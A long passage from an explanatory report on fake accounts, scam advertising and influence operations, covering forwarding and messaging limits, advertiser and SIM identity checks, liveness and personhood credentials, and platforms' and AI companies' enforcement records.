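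Twitter had offered two other resources useful for studying fake accounts. One was a database of state-backed influence operations it had found, including the fake accounts' posts and profile pictures. The other, which researchers had only briefly during the pandemic, was a live record of every deleted or suspended post and account. Deletions exceeded 15% of the whole public stream, according to Bastos. Such a record would let outsiders measure how long accounts survive across the platform, instead of estimating it from purchased likes.

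In August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Academics and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most newsrooms cannot.

While platforms have restricted access to their data, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to give researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 2025, a separate procedure has let regulators order access to internal data for approved projects. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's *Developer Policy* exempts researchers who qualify under Article 40 from its limits on sharing data. The policy also bans publishing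 findings about rule-breaking, and on that point it gives these researchers only an email address to contact.

The law could eventually restore much of what researchers lost, and internal data would be better evidence than the old API supplied, since it could include devices and sign-up details. But the research has to concern serious risks within the EU, so a study of the "Date Bait" scam's Indonesian victims or of an influence campaign aimed at Japan would be hard to fit within that limit. An application process would also be a poor substitute for journalists, who used to be able to look something up in an afternoon.

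### Limits on forwarding

Rate limits are better documented on WhatsApp, where messages spread by forwarding. After false rumours on the app contributed to mob killings in India, WhatsApp limited forwarding there to five chats at a time in 2018 and extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five people to one chat at a time.

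WhatsApp reported that forwarding fell by 25% worldwide after the five-chat limit, and that "highly forwarded" messages fell by 70% within weeks of the one-chat rule. Nobody outside the company can check these figures, because the messages are encrypted and only WhatsApp can count them. The figures also include all kinds of forwarded messages, so they don't show whether false rumours fell more or less than jokes and prayers.

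In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit, using a model of how diseases spread and data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the simulation, the limit considerably delayed the spread of messages but did not stop highly contagious ones from reaching most of the network.

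A simple calculation shows why a cap can do either. Suppose a share p of the people who receive a message forward it, each to c chats with n members. Every forwarder then produces this many new forwarders:

R = p · c · n

If 1% of recipients forward a message and each chat has 50 members, a cap of 20 chats gives an R (the average number of new forwarders each forwarder produces) of 10, a cap of five gives 2.5 and a cap of one gives 0.5. With an R of 10, a message reaches a million new forwarders in six rounds. With 2.5, it takes about 15 rounds. With 0.5, each round is half the size of the last, and a chain averages two forwarders in total, including the person who started it. A cap slows a message while R stays above 1 and shrinks its total audience once R falls below 1.

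The numbers are invented, and real people run out of new chats to forward to, but the threshold helps to explain why WhatsApp's one-chat rule could have a much larger effect than the five-chat limit. Below the threshold, an organised campaign's message no longer spreads by itself, so its audience grows only in proportion to the number of chats the operators post in, and the price of accounts matters again. Delay alone can also help against influence operations, because it gives fact-checkers time and because a false story about a polling station is useless to its author after the polls close.

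Forwarding limits hardly touch romance scams, which depend on private conversations.

### Limits on messages to strangers

In October 2025 WhatsApp announced tests of a monthly limit on the messages that people and businesses can send to others who do not reply, but did not say what the limit would be. This would separate scammers from ordinary users better than a cap on all messages, because most people write to those who write back, while workers in scam compounds start with bulk messages that most recipients ignore.

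The effect of a cap on unanswered messages would depend on its size and on how quickly WhatsApp closes accounts that reach it. If the limit were 100 a month and 5% of strangers replied, a scam centre that contacted 10,000 people would have 9,500 unanswered messages and need 95 accounts. These would cost about $97 at the Cambridge average price for WhatsApp phone codes, a trivial sum for a scam centre. If reaching the limit also led WhatsApp to examine the account, the cap would help more by flagging suspicious accounts than by raising scammers' costs. Neither effect applies once a target replies, so the weeks of trust-building would go on as before.

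X's cap on following has already stopped at least one project, an academic one. The *Follow Nudges* researchers lost access to follower lists and tried to recover the information by having their own accounts follow all 20,000 participants. X allowed 400 new follows a day and stopped each account at 5,000 until enough people followed it back. It also froze several of the researchers' accounts. At those limits, following every participant would have taken at least four accounts, and 50 days if they were used one at a time. A seller of fake followers with thousands of accounts could follow that many people much more easily, although frozen accounts would raise the price.

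### X's limits on reading

On 1 July 2023, the day Reddit's API charges began, Musk announced that X would temporarily limit how many posts people could read. Accounts that paid for verification could read 6,000 posts a day, other accounts 600, and new accounts without verification 300. Musk blamed extreme levels of data scraping and manipulation. Within a day, after many ordinary users had run into the limits, X raised them to 10,000, 1,000 and 500.

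A limit on how many posts an account can read does little to stop a campaign that mainly posts. If anything, it shrinks the campaign's audience, along with everyone else's. Reading limits work better against mass copying, but the first ones, unlike a cap on WhatsApp lookups, were low enough to block people who read a lot. Even at the time, it would have been hard to measure the effect on bots, because the last free API access ended within the same few days.

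The limits also worked better against researchers than against scrapers. Reading the 17 million posts in Hickey and colleagues' original sample within a month, at 500 posts a day per account, would take about 1,100 new accounts. An operator prepared to break the rules could verify those accounts by phone for roughly $110, at the Cambridge average of 10 cents each for X. A university would have to pay the API price of $170,000 or go without the data.

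## What happened after platforms and governments required proof of identity

Phone codes sell for a few cents because a seller can use one number for many accounts. Platforms and governments have responded by asking for proof that is harder to reuse. The table ranks five checks roughly by how hard it is for one person to pass each one for many accounts.

| Check | What passing it shows | Accounts one person can pass it for | Published effect on abuse |
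|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Somebody has a working card | As many as the platform allows per card | None |
| SIM registration | Somebody showed identification to buy the number | As many as the law and the platform allow | Mixed |
| Identity document | Somebody has a document that looks valid | Usually one per document | Scam ads fell in Taiwan and Singapore |
| Live selfie | A face is in front of the camera | Many, unless the platform compares faces | None |
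| Proof of personhood | The holder has not already enrolled | One on each platform | None at scale |

A selfie alone is weaker proof than a document, but the two together show that the person holding the document is its owner. The best evidence on these checks comes from advertisers, whom some governments have required to show identification.

### Advertisers who had to identify themselves

For years, almost anyone could buy an ad on Facebook with an ordinary user account, which required an email address or phone number and a name that Meta did not check. A banned advertiser could return by opening another account. Reuters reported the problem using four years of internal Meta documents, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025). A 2022 analysis in those documents found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products.

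Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time, but regulators thought it did too little with it. In 2024 the regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. About 18% of its advertising there, worth $342 million a year, had been breaking at least one rule against false advertising or banned products, and fines for 1,900 ads would have equalled that revenue.

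Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96% over the following year and that ads impersonating people fell by 94%. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. The results probably differ because Meta tested verification alone, just after it took effect, while the ministry's figures cover a year in which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads, opened a portal for public reports and fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. Meta says user reports of scams also halved worldwide that year, so some of the fall in Taiwan might have happened anyway. Meta's figure is therefore the better estimate of what an identity check does by itself.

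Meta's staff also found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. If that compares totals, advertisers who submitted their details produced a third of it, which verification alone could not have removed.

### Where the blocked ads went

Advertisers on Meta can target several countries at once, and Meta's software divides the budget between them. When Taiwan blocked an unverified advertiser, the software showed its ads more often in the other countries. According to a March 2025 document, "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would move there too. This displacement is unusually quick because the scammer does not have to do anything.

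The rerouting also complicates any attempt to measure the law's effect with a control group. Suppose Taiwan and a neighbouring country each have 100 scam ads. Verification removes 29 from Taiwan, and all 29 reappear next door. A difference-in-differences comparison gives

(71 − 100) − (129 − 100) = −58

so the law seems to work twice as well as the raw figures suggest, although the total is still 200. Meta's staff concluded that verification would have to apply worldwide to reduce scams instead of moving them. The documents do not give the share of ads that moved, so the net effect of Taiwan's rule could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the full 29%.

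Meta could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks. It estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion and might reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the combined cost could reach almost $10 billion in the first year. According to another Reuters report, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, and expected fines of up to $1 billion. On those numbers it had no financial reason to verify everyone, and it decided to do so only where the law required it.

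Meta disputes this account. An internal estimate attributed 10.1% of its 2024 revenue to scams and other prohibited ads, but Horwitz and Tham quote its spokesman, Andy Stone, calling that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". According to The Media Leader, the company later put real scams at perhaps 3 to 4% of revenue, or $5 billion to $7 billion. Stone also says verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

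Horwitz and Tham describe a different kind of friction, in which Meta charges a higher rate to advertisers it suspects of fraud but is not sure enough to ban. In the earlier cost formula, this raises the cost of a view, which should drive out scams with thin margins. More lucrative scams can pay the higher rate, and Meta then earns more from each of their ads.

Reuters' reporting also gives a reason to distrust before-and-after scam counts that rely on Meta's public Ad Library. Japanese regulators were searching the library to see how many scam ads Meta carried. Meta's staff identified the popular search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Within months they were finding none for days at a time, and a prominent legislator praised the improvement. Stone says that removing the ads from the library also removes them from the platform, but the searches no longer showed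 how common scams were among all the ads that people saw.

### Rules in other countries

Other governments have since pressed for verification, mostly for financial ads or risky advertisers. Meta announced that it would make some advertisers name who benefits from an ad and who pays for it (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). The rule covers global campaigns that reach Thailand, which should limit the rerouting of ads into the country but not their diversion to other countries. In Poland, Meta agreed to verify advertisers after a request for a €250 million fine, according to iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026). Google went further voluntarily, announcing universal verification in 2020, and had verified over 90% of its advertisers by 2025. In *Expanding financial advertiser verification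 across Europe*, Google credits its system for financial advertisers with blocking or removing 327.8 million ads worldwide, but does not show whether scams fell.

Meta (2026) plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. The company told The Record that it did not aim for 100% because verification works best as part of a risk-based approach, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But a tenth of Meta's revenue of about $200 billion is $20 billion, so it could meet the target and still earn the $7 billion a year it once estimated came from high-risk scam ads. The target will reduce fraud only if Meta can tell which advertisers are risky without checking who they are.

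On 3 December, the European Commission named advertiser verification as one remedy for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta rejects the preliminary finding that it breached the Act. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its annual revenue, or more than $12 billion. That maximum is more than Meta estimates universal verification would cost.

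Singapore's next set of rules takes effect on 31 January 2027. Chee (2026) reports in *New moves tackling social media ads long overdue* that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok will have to check advertisers against government records and block unlicensed financial firms. Messaging apps will have to show which country an unknown contact is writing from and when the account was opened. Scam losses had already fallen from S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, and the number of cases fell by more than 27%, so a further fall in 2027 would not by itself show that the rules worked. Leong Zhen Yang, a lawyer Chee interviewed, expects some scammers to move to ordinary posts, livestreams and private messages, and others to pose as licensed companies.

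Influence operations faced this kind of check earlier. During the 2016 American election, Russian advertisers posed as American activists, and some paid in roubles. Since 2018 Meta has required an identity document and a confirmed US address from anyone placing political ads there. Reuters gives no figures on whether covert political advertising fell. Under the rule, a foreign sponsor should have to pay more to advertise than an ordinary scammer does, but the rule covers only ads that Meta classes as political. The Chinese team that planned to buy Facebook ads for American audiences evidently still thought they were worth trying.

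### Small fees and paid badges

In October 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, like or reply, on top of verifying a phone number. Those who did not pay could only read. X does not seem to have published the results, so the cost formula is the only guide to the fee's possible effect. The fee would raise the illustrative account price from $0.50 to $1.50. An account that lasts a month would still deliver views for about $0.0006 each, so a scam that earns a cent a view would lose little of its profit. The state with $100,000 would get about 180 million views instead of 460 million. If X removed accounts after a day, the fee would raise the cost of a view above a cent and the scam would lose money.

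Requiring a payment card might matter more than charging a dollar, because a platform can limit how many accounts one card pays for, and bank accounts are harder to replace than phone numbers. But many honest people, especially young and poor ones, do not have a card.

Twitter, now X, once gave its blue check mark to notable people after confirming who they were. Since late 2022 anyone has been able to buy one, which also makes the buyer's replies more prominent. In December 2025 the European Commission found that this design deceives users, because X labels accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who is behind them. The finding was one of the grounds for a €120 million fine, which also covered researchers' access to data. EU law does not require platforms to verify their users, but it prohibits them from falsely claiming to have done so.

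A payment requirement that comes with extra reach can help the campaigns it was meant to deter. A badge at $8 a month would raise the price of the example account from $0.50 to $8.50, and it would pay for itself if it lifted viewers per post from 20 to about 270. That is a large increase for an account with no followers, but not for one whose posts are already spreading, as the Pentagon hoax did with the help of its check mark.

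X's country labels show readers where an account is based, which its owner may prefer to hide. Accounts that had misstated their location became only slightly less active after the labels were introduced, and the labels do little against a scammer whose victims never look at the profile.

### Registered SIM cards

Most countries now require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card, but this does not always make verification codes more expensive. Codes do cost more in Japan and Australia, as expected if registration makes numbers harder to get in bulk. But Russia also requires a passport, and its numbers sold for less than those from Britain, which does not require registration. How strictly a country enforces registration probably matters more than whether it requires it.

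Mexico introduced compulsory mobile phone registration in 2009, partly to stop extortion by phone, and repealed it three years later. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, reported that the Mexican Senate cited a 40% rise in extortion calls between 2009 and 2010. The GSMA has an interest in such examples because operators bear the cost of registration. Drug violence was also rising in Mexico at the time, so the figures can't show that registration increased extortion, but they give no sign that it reduced it.

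Today someone can buy an Indian SIM card, open a WhatsApp account with it, remove the card and keep using the account from another country. To close this loophole, India's Department of Telecommunications ordered WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and five other apps to stop working unless the registered card is active in the phone (*DOT's directions for SIM binding for prevention of misuse of telecommunication identifiers*, 2025). The department blamed the loophole for investment fraud and for "digital arrest" scams, in which a caller posing as the police frightens the victim into paying. India lost more than ₹22,800 crore (about $2.7 billion) to cyber fraud in 2024.

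That figure is from before the rule took effect, and there is no later figure to compare it with yet. The order gave the apps 90 days, but Rediff's *Govt Extends SIM-Binding Deadline for WhatsApp, Telegram Till Dec 31* (2026) reports that the government extended the deadline after industry requests. The government also reportedly dropped a rule that would have logged out web sessions every six hours. Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026) reports that WhatsApp was still resisting as of 2 December. India is the app's biggest market, with more than 500 million users, so the rule could eventually become the largest test of any identity check.

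With SIM binding, a scammer would need to keep the SIM card in a working phone for as long as the account is in use, instead of buying a single code. When police or an operator disconnected a number, the messaging account would stop too, whereas it currently keeps running. Shortening account survival time in this way could be the most useful effect.

The rule has gaps, however. It lets people use their accounts while roaming, so a card taken abroad would still work. It covers only Indian numbers, although an unfamiliar foreign number would make someone impersonating the Indian police less convincing. Cards would also add little to what scams already spend. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described had roughly 260 people contacting victims. Even with several cards each, they would need only about a thousand, and the business already pays far more for each identity. The cost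 of binding would be harder to absorb for the code sellers who supply influence operations with bulk accounts.

### Asking suspected bots for a face

Platforms have generally not asked all their users to prove they are human, but in 2026 two began asking only suspicious accounts to do so. Reddit announced its policy on 25 March, along with an "[App]" label for permitted bots (PPC Land, 2026). According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the checks apply to accounts that show signs of automation, and Reddit may restrict those that fail. Users can pass with Face ID (Apple's facial recognition) or a passkey (a digital key stored on a device that its owner unlocks).

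X followed in October. When its systems flag an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity", X may ask the owner to pass a liveness check, which is meant to show that a live person is present (X, quoted in MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the options as a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID (Apple's fingerprint reader). X also plans to accept a hand wave on camera.

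Neither company appears to have published figures on how many accounts failed or what happened to spam afterwards. The earlier example of rare bots, in which a detector flagged 18,000 bots and 19,600 people, helps to show how a simple second check can make a mediocre detector usable. Banning every flagged account would be indefensible. If the platform instead asks each for a selfie, and 5% of real people cannot or will not comply, it restricts 980 people. Asking all million users would restrict 49,000 people on the same assumption.

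Face ID and passkey checks should stop most unattended bots. A bot with a person nearby should pass, because the checks show only that someone unlocked a device. If each check takes 30 seconds of a worker's time, it would cost an operator between 1 and 8 cents at the wages in Musser's cost model, about the price of a phone code. The cost would rise if platforms repeated the checks often or limited how many accounts could pass on one phone. The checks would cost a romance scammer nothing extra, because a person is already at the keyboard.

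### How well faces hold up against AI

AI can generate faces, which makes selfie-video checks vulnerable in a way that fingerprint readers are not. Public tests give little reassurance, though most are older than the current generators. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of 82 programs from 45 developers that try to detect fakes shown to a camera, such as printed photos and masks. Some did well on a few kinds of fake, but none did well on all of them. The test did not cover AI-generated footage.

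In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested commercial liveness services with AI-altered video and found that most had no specific defence against it, and that the services that did were unreliable. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) ran open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online. The detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts.

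The same problem affects checks that compare a selfie with a photographed passport or driving licence, because AI can alter either picture. NIST's 2025 identity guidelines added safeguards against forged media and footage that never came from the camera. Reading a passport's chip is a stronger check because the issuing government has digitally signed the data on it, but many documents have no chip.

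Detection of fake faces will probably follow the pattern of CAPTCHAs, with each defence lasting until the next generation of models. Methods that rely on a phone's own hardware should last longer, but they don't identify the person, so they can't stop one person from running a hundred accounts.

### One credential per person

Proof of personhood aims to give each person a single credential showing only that they are a real and distinct human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set out two requirements in *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer must limit each person to one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, should be able to trace what the holder does with it.

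These requirements sound incompatible, but cryptography can meet both. An issuer first checks that a person has not enrolled before, for example by inspecting a passport or scanning the eyes. The person's phone creates a secret number s, which it never shows to anyone, and the issuer signs a sealed version of it. When the person joins platform d, the phone calculates a tag

t = H(s, d)

where H is a function that anyone can calculate forwards but nobody can feasibly reverse. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the platform that a valid credential produced the tag without revealing the credential. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same tag and the platform refuses. On another platform the tag is different, so the two companies can't tell that they have the same user.

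Proof of identity matters to a campaign because each new account needs a different person's credential. Suppose an operation rents credentials at an illustrative $10 each. Ten thousand accounts on X would cost $100,000, against about $1,000 in phone codes. Under the cost formula, the state's $100,000 would buy about 30 million views instead of 460 million. When an account is removed, its credential can't be used again. If accounts last 30 days, keeping 10,000 of them running for a year would take about 120,000 different people. If they last one day, it would take more than three and a half million.

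Renting still weakens the scheme, because the cryptography can prove that a credential is genuine but not that its owner is using it. Someone could buy or take credentials from students, poor people and trafficked workers. Platforms could ask holders to confirm their presence from time to time, but a person willing to rent out a credential may also be willing to confirm. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. And if a platform accepts several issuers, one person may be able to get a credential from each and use them to open several accounts.

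The scheme would do less against fraud. Even at $10 an account, a scam that earns a cent a view would stay profitable if its accounts lasted a month. Romance scammers already pay several times that price for an identity. A person could also legitimately let a personal AI agent use their credential, so the credential would show that somebody is responsible for the account but not that a human wrote the messages.

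Reddit is considering one such system, World ID, according to Engadget. The company behind it, which Sam Altman co-founded, scans people with a device called the Orb.

### What identity checks cost everyone else

The oldest objection to identity requirements is that they take away anonymity. A record that deters a scammer can also expose a dissident, a whistleblower or someone hiding from a violent partner. Kanchwala (2026), in *Why India Is Mandating SIM-Binding For WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Other Messaging Apps*, reports that critics of India's SIM-binding rule worry about tracking as well as access. The government presents traceability as the rule's purpose.

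Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim was to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", according to TechSpot. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Reddit prefers outside services that don't learn the user's Reddit name and don't tell Reddit who the user is. Passkeys fit this aim best because they involve no identity record. If a user verifies with a government document, which Reddit lists as another option, some company still has to see it.

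Exclusion affects more people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. In India, a survey reported by Rediff found that a significant proportion of users share phones or SIM cards, and SIM binding could delay their access to messages. The Internet Society's *Signature to Open Letter to DoT on SIM Binding Directive* (2026) describes a joint request for the government to postpone the rule and consult more widely. The risk is more severe under proof of personhood, because someone a platform bans by mistake can't open another account. Such a system would need a good appeals process or a way for people to start afresh every year or so, though fresh starts would also give campaigns new accounts.

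The main reply to both objections is to check only flagged accounts. This spares most users but puts the burden on people whom detectors tend to flag wrongly. In the Telegram tests, these were mostly members of particular political and national groups, who would repeatedly be asked to show their faces while other users never were. Checks would also miss any bot that the detector didn't flag, including the 2,000 in the example.

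Stored documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, many of them submitted to prove age. Platforms can reduce the risk by deleting documents after checking them, or by accepting a signed yes-or-no answer from a government or bank instead.

South Korea tried the broadest identity requirement, and its benefits and harms are both documented. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the real identity of anyone who posted. The Korea Communications Commission found that the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13%. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in August 2012.

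## What the enforcement record shows

Platforms and AI companies publish descriptions of campaigns they have caught. These takedown reports cover real operations and their sponsors, and often give the number of accounts, the money spent on ads and the size of the audience. But each company chooses which cases to describe, and nobody outside the company can count the ones it missed.

### From first signal to removal

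Meta has published the most cases of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. An investigation starts with a lead, such as an automated alert, a search ahead of an election or a tip from another company. Investigators then look for accounts connected to the suspicious ones, perhaps through a shared device or website, and try to find out who is behind them. They judge whether the accounts are deceptive, regardless of what the posts say or which side they favour.

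Meta then removes the whole network at once. It argues on its *Security* page that this makes it harder for operators to return than removing accounts one at a time. It also publishes technical traces, such as web addresses, so that other companies can look for the same operators, and it keeps watching for attempts to return. But accounts presumably stay active while investigators map the rest of the network. Meta seldom reports how long that takes, so its cases add little evidence on how long accounts survive.

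### The published cases

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August 2026, gives figures for twelve networks. The table adds together the followers of each network's Pages, Groups and Instagram accounts, so it may count some people more than once. A dash means Meta gave no figure for ads.

| Run from | Aimed at | Accounts removed | Followers | Spent on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
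| Israel | France, Britain, Australia, Iran and others | 1,259 | 280,500 | $100 |
| France and Spain | France and seven African countries | 14 | 189,600 | $21,400 |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 111 | 100,800 | – |
| Iran | United States | 35 | 79,400 | – |
| Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East, Africa | 16 | 64,600 | $27,600 |
| Russia | Armenia | 38 | 20,000 | – |
| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa and others | 34 | 17,400 | – |
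| Russia | Hungary | 6 | 15,200 | $1,400 |
| Russia | Moldova, United States, Ukraine, Africa | 83 | 8,900 | – |
| Russia | European Union and Ukraine | 14 | 1,300 | – |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | United States and Europe | 88 | 500 | – |
| Russia | France and other Western countries | 15 | 400 | $6,400 |

Seven of the twelve networks had 20,000 followers or fewer, but five had more than 60,000, so operations that get caught can still find an audience. The number of accounts is a poor guide to reach. The network from France and Spain, which probably worked for Russian clients, had 14 accounts and nearly 190,000 followers, while the one from Ukraine and Bulgaria had 88 accounts and 500 followers. Some of the followers may also be fake. The Israeli network, which seems to have been a business with several clients, used clusters of bots to make its main accounts look popular.

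Between 2017, when it began reporting, and August 2026, Meta removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. According to Social Media Today, the totals in late 2024 were 39, 31 and 11. Meta therefore removed 27 more networks in about 20 months, or 16 a year, compared with roughly 12 a year before. There may be more operations, or Meta may be finding a larger share of them. Meta may also be counting smaller networks separately, since some of the Russian ones came from a single group of operators.

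Other platforms publish less about audiences. TikTok's first report of this kind, from 2024, covered 15 operations and 3,000 accounts, according to Techyes. One network of 52 accounts run from Ukraine had 2.6 million followers, more than three times as many as all twelve of Meta's 2026 networks combined. Google's bulletins count the YouTube channels it closes by campaign and country, but generally leave out views.

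Meta now publishes threat reports less often. It released one every quarter until May 2025, when its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covered networks from China, Iran and Romania. In August it announced a new format, and the next report came out in December. Meta's list shows two reports a year since then. The newer reports are much longer and also cover fraud, so the lower frequency doesn't show that Meta enforces its rules less. But outsiders may now learn about an operation months after it ended.

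### A fake think tank with 400 followers

The network with the smallest audience in the table promoted the International Burke Institute, which posed as an academic body based in Israel. The network's Russian operators invented a "sovereignty index" that supposedly measured how independent countries were, and used it to argue that some were losing their independence to the United States, NATO and the EU. They used AI to create fictitious analysts and journalists, including videos of them talking to the camera. They also placed fabricated papers on genuine sites that host academic research.

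Facebook and Instagram users mostly ignored the campaign. When Meta removed it, the operators had spent $6,400 on ads and had about 400 followers, or about $16 per follower. The network from France and Spain spent about 11 cents per follower, although it also found followers in other ways.

OpenAI found the operation before Meta did. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of Russia-based ChatGPT accounts that it banned for promoting the institute. OpenAI shared what it knew, and Meta used the information to find the operation's accounts on its own platforms.

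Facebook's controls had therefore let the operators open accounts and buy ads. The audience was already tiny before anyone removed the network, so the takedown can't explain the low reach. Ad review or the ranking of posts might have kept some people from seeing the material, but the material itself might also have limited the audience, since few people look for a new index of sovereignty. The operators were also on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X, where neither company could remove them.

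### What AI companies can see

AI companies can read what an operator asks a model to do, often including internal plans, but they need other sources to find out whether anyone saw the result. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including a likely task scam from Cambodia and comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. By February 2026, after two years of such reports, OpenAI had concluded that operators typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and rarely use just one platform.

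Much of the work is clerical. The Chinese team that joined American debates about AI also had ChatGPT pull usernames out of text, strip out links, format data for worksheets and polish work reports, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a more automated case, in which a commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

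Generative AI is now common in these campaigns. Meta found it in every network in its August report, though sometimes only in the profile pictures. The Israeli network had connected its bots to a commercial AI service that wrote comments to suit each post.

An AI company's ban takes away only one tool, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it. The bans seem more useful as a source of tips, as they were with the fake think tank. Even in that case, the operators could switch to an open model, whereas operators lose a Page's followers when a platform removes the Page.

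### Doppelganger keeps coming back

Doppelganger is the most persistent Russian influence operation that Meta tracks. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. Since late 2024 its operators have tried to place large numbers of ads with an image, a little text and no link, aimed mainly at Germany, France and Israel. They don't try to build a following, and Meta reports that its automated systems typically block the ads before anyone sees them.

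In late January 2026 the activity stopped suddenly, and Meta does not explain why. It resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. The ads accused the opposition party Tisza of shady deals with Brussels, and Meta removed the accounts behind them before the vote. By late May the campaign was targeting France and Germany again but had dropped Israel.

Meanwhile the organisations behind Doppelganger had started other campaigns. One was the Social Design Agency's network aimed at the EU and Ukraine, which had 1,300 followers. A second organisation, ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019, ran the networks aimed at Armenia, with 20,000 followers, and Moldova, with 8,900. The same contractor had worked on Doppelganger and one of Dialog's networks.

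Meta argues that steady pressure forces the operators to keep changing and makes their campaigns worse. But the original ads reached almost nobody and gained no followers, while the newer campaigns gained some. Blocking a method that didn't work may have pushed the operators towards methods that work slightly better. Meta's defences have probably limited the harm, since the audiences are still small, but the operators have not given up after four years of takedowns.

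A contractor may also continue for reasons unrelated to views. If a government client pays for output, the contractor must show that it is producing ads, much as the Chinese status reports included counts of posts that hardly anybody shared. Higher costs would deter such an operation only if the sponsor ran out of money or began to ask what the ads achieved.

### Accounts from scam centres

Meta removed 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the twelve influence networks, but its removals for fraud were far larger. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, removed 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres in the first half of 2025, or about 37,000 a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025). On Facebook and Instagram, Meta removed another 10.9 million scam-centre accounts and 159 million scam ads during 2025,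 according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026).

At the Cambridge average of $1.02 for a WhatsApp phone code, replacing 6.8 million accounts would cost about $7 million, a tiny fraction of what cyber fraud costs India alone. But the price of a code understates the loss if WhatsApp removes an account halfway through a romance scam, because the scammer also loses weeks of work and perhaps the victim. If WhatsApp removes the account before it has sent a message, the scammer loses only the price of the code. The 6.8 million total does not show how many removals were of each kind.

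Meta found about 575,000 unused Facebook accounts in Pakistan. Someone had created them in bursts and left them dormant, probably so that they would look old and trustworthy by the time a scammer used them. The accounts did nothing that a behavioural detector could notice, but their names helped expose them. A program had apparently assembled the names from Hindi letters without regard for the language, producing unpronounceable combinations. At 8 cents each, the new accounts would have been worth about $46,000, and more once they had aged. Meta suspects that one group makes such accounts and another uses them, which is also how the sellers of phone codes work.

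Recent operations have combined account removals with arrests and other measures. In March 2026, Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026) reported 21 arrests alongside the removals. In May, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups, while the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million and Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts. SpaceX also cut off thousands of the satellite internet kits that scam compounds used, and Thai police arrested 63 people. Money, internet connections and staff are harder to replace than Facebook accounts, so these measures may have hurt the scammers more than the 1.4 million removals did.

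Enforcement did not end the scam business. Meta sees signs that pressure in Southeast Asia has pushed scam centres elsewhere, and authorities in Sri Lanka arrested more than a thousand foreign nationals in connection with cybercrime this year. Scammers also change their tactics. After Meta improved its detection of fake celebrity endorsements, user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, and scammers began to pose as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers instead.

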